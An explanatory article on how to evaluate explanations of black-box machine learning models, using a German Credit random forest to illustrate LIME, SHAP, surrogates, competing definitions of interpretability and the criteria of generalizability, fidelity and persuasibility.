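# How to evaluate the interpretability of black-box models: generalizability, fidelity and persuasibility

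## What is being evaluated when a black-box model is explained?

In machine learning, interpretability is roughly the extent to which a person can understand why a model produces its outputs. Many models that make consequential predictions about people, in lending, medicine and criminal justice, are too complicated for anyone to understand by inspecting them. Researchers have built methods that produce explanations of such models, and evaluating a model's interpretability mostly means evaluating those explanations.

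German Credit is a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained a random forest (a model that pools the outputs of many decision trees) on 800 of the applications to predict which applicants were bad credit risks. The forest gave one applicant, instance 18, a 70% probability of being a bad risk. This was above the researchers' cut-off of 25%, so the application counts as a refusal. The applicant would presumably like to know why, and American lenders have a legal duty to give the principal reasons for a refusal (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

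One possible explanation of a loan applicant's predicted risk is a list of the three features that most affected it, each with a signed number such as +0.135. The 48-month loan term and a checking account balance between 0 and 200 Deutschmarks raised the predicted risk, while the applicant's credit history lowered it.

Another answer is a small decision tree trained to imitate the forest. The study did not build one, but such a tree might have a branch that refuses a loan longer than 36 months if the balance is under 200 marks, and the applicant could follow it.

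The applicant could instead get a few sentences of plain English. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, turned the list and the applicant's details into a short letter, which describes 48 months as "dramatically longer than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants".

### The vocabulary

The forest is a *black-box model*, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. The forest is too complicated even for the people who trained it. A three-line rule would be just as opaque to an applicant if the lender kept it secret and returned only yes or no.

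An *explanation* is information, in any form, given to a person about why a model behaves as it does. This definition covers the list, the tree and the letter, and is close to the one used in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019). Rudin reports a narrower usage, in which an explanation is a second model that replicates most of the black box's behavior. Rudin would rather people didn't call such a model an explanation, and considers "summary of predictions" less misleading, because a second model can reproduce the outputs without reproducing the calculation.

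All three answers above are *post-hoc* explanations, which means a separate method produced them after the model was finished. An *intrinsic* explanation is the model itself, when it is simple enough to understand directly. A decision tree can be either kind. If the lender uses the tree to decide loans, it is an intrinsic explanation and can't misrepresent the model, because it is the model. If the lender decides loans with a forest and shows people the tree, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong about the forest.

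Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation, like the list or the letter, covers one prediction. A *global* explanation covers the model's whole behavior, as the tree is supposed to.

A *feature attribution* is an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction, like the list. For an image, the features are pixels or patches, and the numbers usually appear as a heatmap. A *surrogate* is a simple model that someone builds to imitate a black-box model and reads in its place, like the imitating tree. The letter is a translation of a feature attribution, so it can be wrong because the attribution misdescribes the forest or because the letter misdescribes the attribution.

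### Four common methods

**LIME**, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains one prediction by poking at the model around it. The method makes thousands of altered copies of the input, runs each through the black box and records the output. It then fits a linear model to those results, giving more weight to the copies that are closer to the original. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimizes

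$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black box, $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is a simplified description of that copy (which words are present, say), $\pi_x(z)$ measures how close the copy is to the original input $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that keeps the number of features small. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. The idea is that a very curvy function can still look straight from close up. When it doesn't, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find.

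**SHAP**, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapts a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a joint payout among players. The players here are the features, and the payout is the gap between the model's average output and its output for this applicant. Imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time, and crediting each change in the expected output to the feature just revealed. The trouble is that the order matters. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the average predicted risk is 0.30, that learning only the loan's length raises it to 0.50, that learning only the balance raises it to 0.40, and that learning both raises it to 0.70. If length comes first, length earns 0.20 and balance earns 0.20. If balance comes first, balance earns 0.10 and length earns 0.30. SHAP takes the average over all orders: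 0.25 for length, 0.15 for balance. These add up to exactly the 0.40 that needed explaining. The general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $v(S)$ is the expected output given only the features in $S$, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. Lundberg and Lee show that, once $v$ is fixed, no other additive attribution has three properties they consider desirable, one of which is that the contributions sum to the output. The German Credit forest uses 17 features, hence 131,072 subsets, so software usually approximates the sum or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model. The list for applicant 18 came from a version specialized to trees.

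A **partial dependence plot** is a global method. To plot the effect of loan duration, we set every application in the dataset to a 6-month loan, leave everything else unchanged, run them all through the forest and average the predicted risk. We repeat this for 12 months, 18 months and so on, and draw the curve. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* describes two ways the curve can mislead. If features are correlated, the averaging includes impossible cases. For example, a plot of walking speed against height will include people who are two meters tall and weigh less than 50 kg. And if a feature raises the prediction for half the data and lowers it for the other half, the two effects can cancel, so the curve is flat even though the feature affects every prediction.

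**Distillation** produces the surrogate. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) estimates the distribution of inputs, samples as many new inputs as it needs, and labels them with the black box. It then grows a decision tree on these labelled inputs one split at a time, sampling new inputs for each branch so that deep branches have enough data. The procedure needs only the black box's outputs. In one test, it distilled a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features into a tree of 31 nodes. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) instead uses trees to divide the data into regions and fits a simple additive model in each.

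A surrogate can match a black-box model's predictions without using the same features. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the datasets Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate that does use race could copy the predictions fairly well. Anyone reading the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the model predicts arrest because a person is black.

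### No answer key

Predictions are straightforward to score. German Credit records whether each applicant was a good or bad risk, and the forest's predictions matched that record for 76% of the 200 applications that Van den Bulck and colleagues held out of training. But the dataset doesn't record why the forest refused applicant 18, so an explanation of that refusal can't be checked the same way. Molnar, in the chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, calls this annoying because people in machine learning expect a benchmark for everything, and real-world data doesn't provide one for explanations.

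*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "the true reasons". They can be the reasons in the world, such as what actually makes borrowers default, or the reasons in the model, which are what actually changes its output. An explanation of a model is about the second kind. If a model that predicts defaults relies on a coincidence in the data, a correct explanation names that coincidence, and a credit expert has no special ability to judge whether the explanation is correct.

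Looking inside the model doesn't settle how to explain it. The forest's owner can print out every split in every tree, but nobody has settled how to reduce those splits to three reasons and three numbers. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. When the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output goes from 0 to 1. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because neither can raise the output without the other. The paper's own method, integrated gradients, adds up the function's slope along the straight line between the two points. It gives all the credit to the first input, which is the smaller one the whole way. Both answers are defensible even though the function is fully known, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one.

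Attribution methods disagree substantially when applied to real models. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings, 0 no relation). They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, since each one involves a choice about what it means for a feature to be absent or what to compare the input with. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that explanation research needs better foundations, finds no formal gold-standard definition for feature-based explanations.

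An obvious test is to remove a feature and see whether the model's output changes, but something has to replace the removed value. Replacing the loan length in a loan application, for example, may create an application unlike any the model has seen. Sundararajan and colleagues found the same problem with images. If blotting out supposedly important pixels lowers the model's score, the pixels may have been important, or the score may have dropped only because the image was altered. They report that none of the empirical tests they could think of could distinguish between side effects of altering the data, flaws in the model and flaws in the attribution method.

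The remaining option is to look at the explanation and judge whether it makes sense, as people do by default. This fails for a related reason. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier labeled a photo of a husky as a wolf, and LIME highlighted the snow in the background. Snow is a bad reason to call something a wolf, but the explanation was right and the model was at fault. The researchers knew this because they had deliberately trained the model on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Someone who sees the same explanation without knowing how the model was trained can't tell whether the model looks at snow or the explanation method has highlighted the wrong patch.

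A sensible-looking heatmap can also mislead. As Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying VXAI*, if the highlighted region looks reasonable, the model and the explanation method may both be sound, or a faulty method may be masking a flaw in the model. If the region looks odd, either one could be at fault. Judging by eye gives the right verdict only when both are sound. In the loan data, for example, the SHAP values show that having *no* checking account counts in an applicant's favor with this forest. That seems backwards, so a letter telling the applicant that the missing account hurt the application would sound more plausible, but it would contradict the attribution it was supposed to translate. Van den Bulck and colleagues found smaller language models writing letters of this sort.

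Intrinsic explanations mostly avoid the ambiguity about whether an odd result comes from the model or from the explanation method. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a readable model of pneumonia deaths that contained the rule that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk. The rule looked wrong, but it was part of the model itself, so a separate explanation method could not have introduced it. It arose because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients aggressively.

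Researchers can test explanations of black-box models by setting up cases where they know the reasons for a prediction in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that could use at most ten features for any prediction, then counted how many of those features LIME recovered (over 90%). Miró-Nicolau and colleagues generate artificial data from which they can remove a component without leaving a strange-looking gap. Failing either test counts heavily against an explanation method, but a pass is harder to interpret, because people don't need explanations of models simple enough for the reasons to be known in advance.

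Because there is no general ground truth for explanations, researchers test them for properties a good explanation should have. Yang and colleagues sort these tests into three kinds, which measure whether what a person learns from the explanation applies to new cases (generalizability), whether the explanation accurately reflects the model (fidelity), and whether people can understand and use it (persuasibility).

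## Why is there no agreed definition of interpretability?

Researchers often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean by it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) asked whether they share a definition that nobody has written down, and concluded from the literature that they don't. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined, and the survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* finds no formal definition in AI.

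### The main candidates

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call a machine learning system interpretable if it can be explained or presented in terms a person understands. They based this on a dictionary definition and admit that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive.

The computer scientist Tim Miller defines interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. His *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews what philosophers and psychologists have learned about how people explain things to each other. According to this research, people usually want to know why something happened instead of something else, and they expect to hear one or two causes, not all of them.

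*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines its subject as the extraction of relevant knowledge about relationships in data. Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about. The journal version adds relationships "learned by the model", which may not hold in the world.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, start from how someone builds the model. An interpretable model obeys constraints that make it easier for people to understand, and the constraints depend on the domain. For loan data, a sensible constraint might be that the model uses few features. For photographs that would be silly, since nobody would find a model more understandable because it looked at only six pixels. In symbols, the modeler looks for the model $f$ that minimizes

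$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) + C \cdot \text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

where the $z_i$ are the training cases and $C$ sets how much accuracy the modeler will trade for a lower penalty. The modeler can also impose hard limits, such as a maximum tree depth. The formula leaves open what the penalty is, and each domain has to fill that in.

Lipton doesn't offer a single definition, and instead divides the concept up. *Transparency* is about how the model works, and it comes at three levels:

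- **Simulatability**: a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation in reasonable time. (Researchers who test explanations usually use the word for something weaker, namely how well a person who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs.)
- **Decomposability**: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- **Algorithmic transparency**: people understand the training procedure, for example because they can prove that it settles on a unique solution.

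*Post-hoc interpretability* is about what else we can learn from the model, whether or not we know how it works. Lipton includes verbal explanations, visualizations, local explanations and lists of similar cases in this category.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model with thousands of features isn't simulatable, and one with heavily engineered features isn't decomposable, so the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks aren't doesn't always hold. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) likewise rejects the generalization that linear regressions and decision trees are always simulatable and neural networks never are. Lipton points out that even readable weights can mislead, because the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes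 features like old age. He adds that humans manage to explain themselves to each other despite having none of the three kinds of transparency.

The German Credit forest shows how far apart the definitions are. Take the forest together with the feature attribution and the letter for applicant 18, and ask whether it is interpretable:

| Definition | Verdict on the forest |
|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Yes, if the letter is clear enough for the applicant |
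| Miller | Partly. The attribution explains why the risk is above average, but the applicant wants to know why the forest didn't approve the loan |
| Murdoch and colleagues | Yes for a lender who learns something useful about borrowers, perhaps not for the applicant |
| Rudin and colleagues | No. Nobody constrained the forest so that people could follow it |
| Lipton, transparency | Not simulatable, though each individual split is readable |
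| Lipton, post-hoc | Yes |

### What the disagreement is about

Researchers disagree partly over whether interpretability is a property of the model. Rudin and colleagues treat it mostly as something a modeler builds in, but *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) ties explainability to the background knowledge of a selected group of people, so that calling a decision tree explainable is like calling a book readable, which depends on the reader. If this is right, a researcher can't score a model's interpretability without naming the audience. Lipton's position suggests that this dependence on the audience has limits. What counts as "reasonable time" to work through a model is subjective, but because human cognition is limited, the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude, and a large random forest would take any audience too long to work through by hand.

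People also disagree about whether interpretability means understanding a model's mechanism or its output. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) gives both Miller's definition, which is about understanding causes, and another that defines interpretability as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. A person can have one kind of understanding without the other. A loan officer who has watched a random forest make many decisions might predict the next one quite well with no idea how the model works, while the engineer who trained it knows how it works but probably couldn't predict a borderline case without running it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of neural networks, firmly favor understanding the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy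 of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract, and that these explanations should be causal and falsifiable.

Researchers also want interpretability for different purposes. Lipton found five in the literature: trusting the model, generating hypotheses about causes in the world, judging whether the model will work in new conditions, giving a human decision-maker more information, and checking that decisions are fair. An explanation can serve one of these and be useless for another. Three reasons for a refusal might help applicant 18 contest it, but an auditor could learn almost nothing from them about whether the forest treats women worse than men. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medicine is a problem only insofar as it threatens two purposes: making sure that a model generalizes,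 and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. Two researchers could agree on the audience, and agree that mechanism is what matters, but still want different explanations because they would use them for different purposes.

### Could we drop the concept?

*Against Interpretability* (Maya Krishnan, 2020) argues that if people want interpretability only for the sake of something else, perhaps they should ask for that instead. It starts from the claim that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical property, such as having few parameters, captures it. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing the paper under the same title, explains one source of confusion: to "understand" a prediction might mean understanding the process that produced it or understanding what justifies it. When we ask a person why they gave an answer, for example,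 we want their justification rather than an account of which neurons fired.

The second step in Krishnan's argument is that the purposes interpretability is meant to serve don't require the concept. A lender who worries that the forest discriminates against women can compare its refusal rates and error rates for women and men, which doesn't seem to involve interpreting the forest. Krishnan thinks that the focus on interpretability treats one possible solution as the problem, which makes the other solutions harder to see.

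Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find Krishnan's argument too hasty. They suggest that interpretability may have some value in itself, but concede that the obvious argument for this (science aims at understanding) falls short, because scientists want to understand phenomena worth studying and a credit model may not be one. Their better point is that interpretability could be an all-purpose means, like money. Money is only good for what it buys, but it would be odd to tell people to forget about money and pursue food and housing directly. The analogy is a fair answer to Krishnan's second step, but it doesn't help much with the first, because money, unlike interpretability, comes in units.

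Three years before Krishnan's paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim gave what seems to be the best reply to it. They argue that people need explanations when they can't completely state what they want from a model. They call this *incompleteness* and distinguish it from uncertainty, such as that in an estimate of a missile's position, which statistics can handle. Nobody can list in advance every way a credit model might be unfair, and comparing refusal rates for men and women only catches a kind of unfairness that someone has thought of. Similarly, someone had to see the pneumonia model's rule that asthmatics were low-risk to realize that something was wrong. Asthma did predict lower risk in the hospital data, so testing accuracy on that data wouldn't have exposed the problem, and it's hard to imagine anyone writing a special test for it beforehand.

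Even on this reply, Krishnan's advice looks right where people can state the goal precisely, and Doshi-Velez and Kim more or less agree. They observe that rigorous research on fairness and privacy flourished once researchers had formal criteria, without needing interpretability. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

### A formal definition

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, think that the trouble with existing definitions is that they don't tell anyone how to build an interpretable model. Their replacement is roughly that a model is interpretable to you if you, reasoning in your own terms, reach the same results as the model does. Formally, let $m$ be the model, $h$ the user's own way of drawing conclusions, and $\tau$ a translation from the model's variables into the user's. Then $m$ is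 interpretable to that user if

$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

A model has what Barbiero and colleagues call *inference equivariance* if two procedures always give the same answer. In the first, the model computes an output and we translate it into the user's terms. In the second, we translate the input into the user's terms and the user works out the answer.

The original example is about recognizing even digits, but a loan model works just as well. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no inputs: $X_1$ is 1 if the loan is longer than 36 months, and $X_2$ is 1 if the balance is under 200 marks. It outputs a probability that the loan will go bad. The translation turns $X_1 = 1$ into "long loan", $X_2 = 1$ into "low balance", and any probability above 25% into "refuse". Ana believes the lender refuses people who have both a long loan and a low balance, while Ben believes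 either one is enough.

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Model's probability | Translated output | Ana's answer | Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | approve | approve | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | approve | approve | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | approve | approve | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The model is interpretable to Ana, who matches it on every row, but only partially interpretable to Ben, who matches it on two of the four. Under this definition, interpretability therefore depends on the user and is a matter of degree.

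Ana's success depends a lot on the translation. If it had kept the probabilities, she would have had to come up with 0.15 and 0.20 herself, and she would probably have failed. A translation can also be wrong. If it turned both values of $X_1$ into "long loan", the second and fourth rows would look identical to Ana. Since the model approves one and refuses the other, no rule she adopted would get both right.

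The difficulty comes when someone tries to check the condition on a real model. Agreement on the training cases doesn't guarantee agreement on new ones, so a guarantee requires every row of the table, and the number of rows grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels already has $2^{100}$ possible versions, about $10^{30}$. (Barbiero and colleagues say that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. It doesn't, by a very wide margin, but at a billion rows per second the check would still take about 40 trillion years.)

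They propose shrinking the table. Suppose the output depends on the image only through five yes-or-no concepts, such as "round" or "red". Formally, once we know the concepts $C$, no pixel $X_j$ gives any further information about the output $Y$, so $I(Y; X_j \mid C) = 0$, where $I$ measures shared information. The table then has 32 rows, and a person could check it in a few minutes. They prove that checking takes fewer steps than checking the full table only if such a compression exists and the translation preserves what the concepts mean. This shifts much of the difficulty to establishing that the five concepts leave nothing out and that "round" means the same to the user as it does in the model.

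The same group has since decided that matching outputs isn't enough, because a user can predict a model's results without understanding its internal behavior. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) keeps inference equivariance but adds three conditions. The model must discard information irrelevant to the task, its concepts must mean what the user's concepts mean, and it must have a form the user can reason about, such as a linear model for a user who can only think in linear terms. They also argue that feature attributions such as LIME and SHAP fail the condition about discarding information, because they work on the original inputs and don't guarantee a smaller set of concepts that captures everything relevant. By this standard, the most common explanations of black-box models don't make interpretability any easier to verify.

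In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) assume a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. They derive what makes a model interpretable from three premises: the model and the user agree on what each concept means, the concepts fully determine the output, and the model combines them in ways that the user can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the third premise, however clear each condition is. The theory seems usable, since language models built to satisfy it performed as well as equivalent opaque ones. But the researchers say that other users would need other premises, which would yield different theories of interpretability, much as changing Euclid's postulates yields different geometries. The paper therefore provides a template for defining interpretability for different users.

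### What physical scientists want instead

Definitions of interpretability disagree about Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which he had published by 1619. The laws are short, and an astronomer who knew them could work out how a planet would move, so by the standard of inference equivariance they were interpretable to that astronomer. *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* (Rowan and Doostan, 2025) says they were not, because Kepler did not know why they held. By the paper's definition, they became interpretable about 70 years later, when Newton derived them from his mechanics and the law of gravity.

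Rowan and Doostan propose that a learned model in the physical sciences is interpretable when scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or when it is an empirical component of a model they can derive that way. They argue against their field's habit of associating interpretability with short equations. All 16 papers they reviewed on discovering equations from data made this association, and only two also associated interpretability with physical mechanism.

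The equation $u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2$, with both coefficients positive, is a counterexample to the idea that short equations are always interpretable. If $F$ is the force on the end of a beam and $u$ is how far the end moves, an engineer recognizes the first term as ordinary elasticity and the second as stiffening. The equation also implies that beyond some point pushing harder bends the beam less, but the engineer knows to ignore that. If $F$ is instead hours of study and $u$ is a test score relative to the average, the equation is just as short, but nobody can say what the terms stand for or whether scores really fall beyond some amount of study.

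Under this definition, a newly discovered basic principle can't be interpretable, because there is nothing more basic to derive it from. Rowan and Doostan accept this awkward consequence. The definition is also of little use to a lender, because borrowing has no basic principle comparable to the conservation of energy.

Physicists don't agree on what "interpretability" means either. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting it to scientific knowledge. By this definition, Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value. Rowan and Doostan use "interpretability" for something close to what Gambhir and colleagues call explainability, so the meaning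 of a claim that Kepler's laws were "interpretable" depends on which definition the writer uses.

Rudin and colleagues suspect that interpretability may have no single best definition, but they don't see this as an obstacle. Researchers already measure predictive performance with many metrics, such as accuracy, precision and recall, and choose among them to suit the problem.

### Measuring without a definition

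Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that most evaluation of interpretability relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed instead sorting evaluations by how close they come to real use.

An *application-grounded* evaluation has real users do the real task. For the forest, this could mean counting how many of its mistaken refusals loan officers catch on review, with and without the feature attributions. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with explanations that people write for each other. Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence available, but it is slow and expensive because it takes up the working time of people such as loan officers and doctors.

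In a *human-grounded* evaluation, lay people do a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the forest's decision from an explanation and an application, or say what change to the application would alter the forest's decision. In the prediction task, a volunteer's answer counts as correct if it matches the forest's decision, even a bad one, because the task tests understanding of the forest rather than the ability to judge who will repay a loan.

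A *functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy, such as the number of nodes in a surrogate tree, and counts a smaller tree as more interpretable. This costs less than a study with people, and it makes sense when a method is immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical. But it assumes that someone has already shown, with people, that smaller trees are easier to understand. Some comparisons also have no obvious proxy, such as comparing a model that uses few features with one that presents a few typical cases as its explanation.

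For Doshi-Velez and Kim, the open problem is to find out which proxies predict success on which real tasks. They imagined a table with a row for every real task and a column for every method, where each cell measures how well people did that task with that method. Researchers could then use statistical techniques to look for the factors that make an explanation work. But filling in each cell would take an experiment in a real application, and researchers use proxies to avoid that expense.

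## What do the three criteria say, and how do they compare with other lists?

Yang and colleagues proposed three criteria because they doubted that any single standard could work. People want different things from an explanation. An engineer checking that a self-driving car is safe may want a detailed one, while the driver wants one short enough to take in on the road. But pleasing people can't be the whole standard. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's satisfaction with explanations depended largely on how long they took to respond and had no clear relation to accuracy. They also think it would be unethical to manipulate an explanation to suit its readers.

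### The definitions

*Generalizability* is "an indicator for generalization performance" of the knowledge and guidance that an explanation provides. It matters because people use explanations to learn something, and a lesson that holds only for the cases it came from is of little use. If a loan officer learns from a surrogate tree of the German Credit forest to be wary of loans over 36 months when the balance is under 200 marks, that lesson should also hold for next month's applicants.

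*Fidelity* is how accurately an explanation shows the evidence that the model actually used. Intrinsic explanations have full fidelity, but according to Yang and colleagues, no post-hoc explanation of a single prediction does.

*Persuasibility* is how useful an explanation is to people, which the paper treats as a matter of "subjective satisfaction or comprehensibility". Because it depends on the reader, the paper limits comparisons of persuasibility to explanations for the same users and the same task.

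The criteria form three tiers, with generalizability at the bottom, fidelity in the middle and persuasibility at the top. A person first needs knowledge that is true for the task, then wants to know whether the explanation describes the system reliably, and only then asks whether it makes a difference in practice. The lower two tiers are mainly for developers, and persuasibility mainly for end-users.

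To get an overall score, an evaluator would fix the data, users and metrics for each tier and combine the results, for example in a weighted sum:

$$Q = w_G\,G + w_F\,F + w_P\,P$$

Here $G$, $F$ and $P$ are the scores for generalizability, fidelity and persuasibility, and the weights depend on the application and the audience. A weighted sum fits awkwardly with the tiers because it lets a very persuasive explanation make up for being unfaithful, which shouldn't be possible if fidelity is a precondition for persuasibility to matter. A minimum score for each tier would fit better. Dembinsky and colleagues list other proposals, such as a harmonic mean, which drops sharply when one score is low, but they find no consensus on how to combine scores.

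### What the scheme leaves out

Yang and colleagues describe three other properties but leave them out of the scheme because they consider them relevant only to particular methods or applications, and because each depends on the model as well as the explanation.

- **Robustness**: similar cases get similar explanations. If two applicants differ by one mark in their balance and both get a refusal, they should hear roughly the same reasons.
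- **Capability**: how often the method can produce an explanation at all. This matters for methods that search for an explanation and may not find one, as in some recommender systems.
- **Certainty**: whether the explanation reflects how unsure the model is.

They also acknowledge three gaps in the evaluations they reviewed. Most of these evaluations ignore *causality*, so an explanation could score well even though a confounder or a feature interaction has hidden what drives the prediction. They also don't measure *completeness*, so we can't tell whether an explanation gives all the reasons or whether a better one exists. And they give too little weight to *novelty*, because they reward explanations that people already find helpful. A doctor facing a new disease shouldn't discard an explanation merely because it doesn't match existing medical knowledge, though it is hard to distinguish a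 novel explanation from a noisy one.

### What does an explanation have to predict?

Defining generalizability as generalization performance is nearly circular. The definition also does not specify what an explanation must get right about new cases. The loan officer's rule about long loans with low balances could hold because those loans tend to go bad or because the forest tends to refuse them.

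Yang and colleagues' examples suggest the first reading. For a readable model, they would measure accuracy on test data, and they cite a study that scored a neural network's surrogate in much the same way. But they caution that an explanation's generalizability isn't necessarily the same as the model's predictive power, unless the model is its own explanation.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, make the choice explicit. They turn an explanation $E$ into a predictor $g_E$ by adding up the effects that the explanation assigns to the features, and then compute

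$$Q(E) = R^2(g_E, t)$$

on held-out data. $R^2$ measures how much of the variation in the target $t$ the predictor accounts for, and a perfect predictor scores 1. If $t$ is the true outcome, the score shows how much of the original task the explanation retains. If $t$ is the black box's own output, they call the score a measure of fidelity. So on the second reading of the loan officer's rule, generalizability is just fidelity on new cases.

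Whether a surrogate is compared with the model's predictions or with the true outcomes can make a large difference. The German Credit forest was wrong about 48 of the 200 held-out applications (24%). A surrogate tree that was also wrong about 48 would be equally accurate. But if its errors were all on different applicants, it would disagree with the forest on 96 of the 200 and match it only 52% of the time. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, therefore recommend comparing the surrogate's predictions directly with the model's rather than comparing their accuracies. This advice also counts against the fidelity tests for surrogates that Yang and colleagues describe, to the extent that those tests rely on the gap in predictive performance between surrogate and model.

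Other researchers use "generalizability" in still other ways. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) randomly splits a set of images in two and measures how closely the most common explanations in each half match. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, test whether one language model's written reasoning leads other models to the same answer. On 100 medical calculation problems, sharing reasoning raised the models' agreement from 25% to as much as 66%, but some of the new agreement was on wrong answers, so an explanation can generalize in this sense and still be false about the world.

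### What does persuasibility measure?

Persuasibility combines understanding, satisfaction and usefulness, and an explanation can have one without the others. The German Credit forest counts having no checking account in an applicant's favor. A clear letter that included this fact would be easy to understand but hard to believe. A lender looking for mistakes in the forest would find the letter useful, but an applicant probably wouldn't. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) also says that an explanation can be comprehensible but seem implausible at first, especially if it challenges what people already believe.

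One standard test measures plausibility, or whether an explanation picks out what a person would have picked out. In studies that Yang and colleagues describe, people draw a box around the object in a photograph, and researchers score a heatmap by how much it overlaps with the box. Nobody has to read the explanation to get this score, so the score doesn't measure whether people understand the explanation or can use it.

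The name "persuasibility" is also unfortunate. Yang and colleagues warn that pursuing satisfaction too far could produce explanations that persuade users without really interpreting the system. Because persuasibility counts user satisfaction, it seems to reward such explanations.

### Is generalizability the foundation?

Yang and colleagues put generalizability at the bottom because they see it as the foundation for the other two criteria. The classifier that recognized wolves by the snow behind them is a counterexample. LIME's explanation was faithful, but looking for snow is an unreliable way to tell wolves from huskies in new photographs, so the explanation had fidelity without generalizability. If generalizability instead means predicting the model's output on new photographs, the explanation might generalize well, but generalizability would then be a form of fidelity and couldn't also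 be its foundation.

They partly concede the point, acknowledging that evaluators usually assume a well-trained model, that this assumption often fails, and that a faithful explanation of a poor model may not be a good explanation. They suggest letting the model's performance guide the measurement of fidelity. This seems like the wrong fix. Someone auditing a bad model especially needs a faithful explanation of it, and a fidelity score lowered by the model's errors would lead the auditor away from the explanation that reveals them. It would be better to report the model's accuracy and the explanation's fidelity separately.

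The ordering makes more sense for someone who will use the explanation to make decisions. If the loan officer plans to apply the surrogate tree by hand, it matters much more that the tree is right about borrowers than that it matches the forest's predictions.

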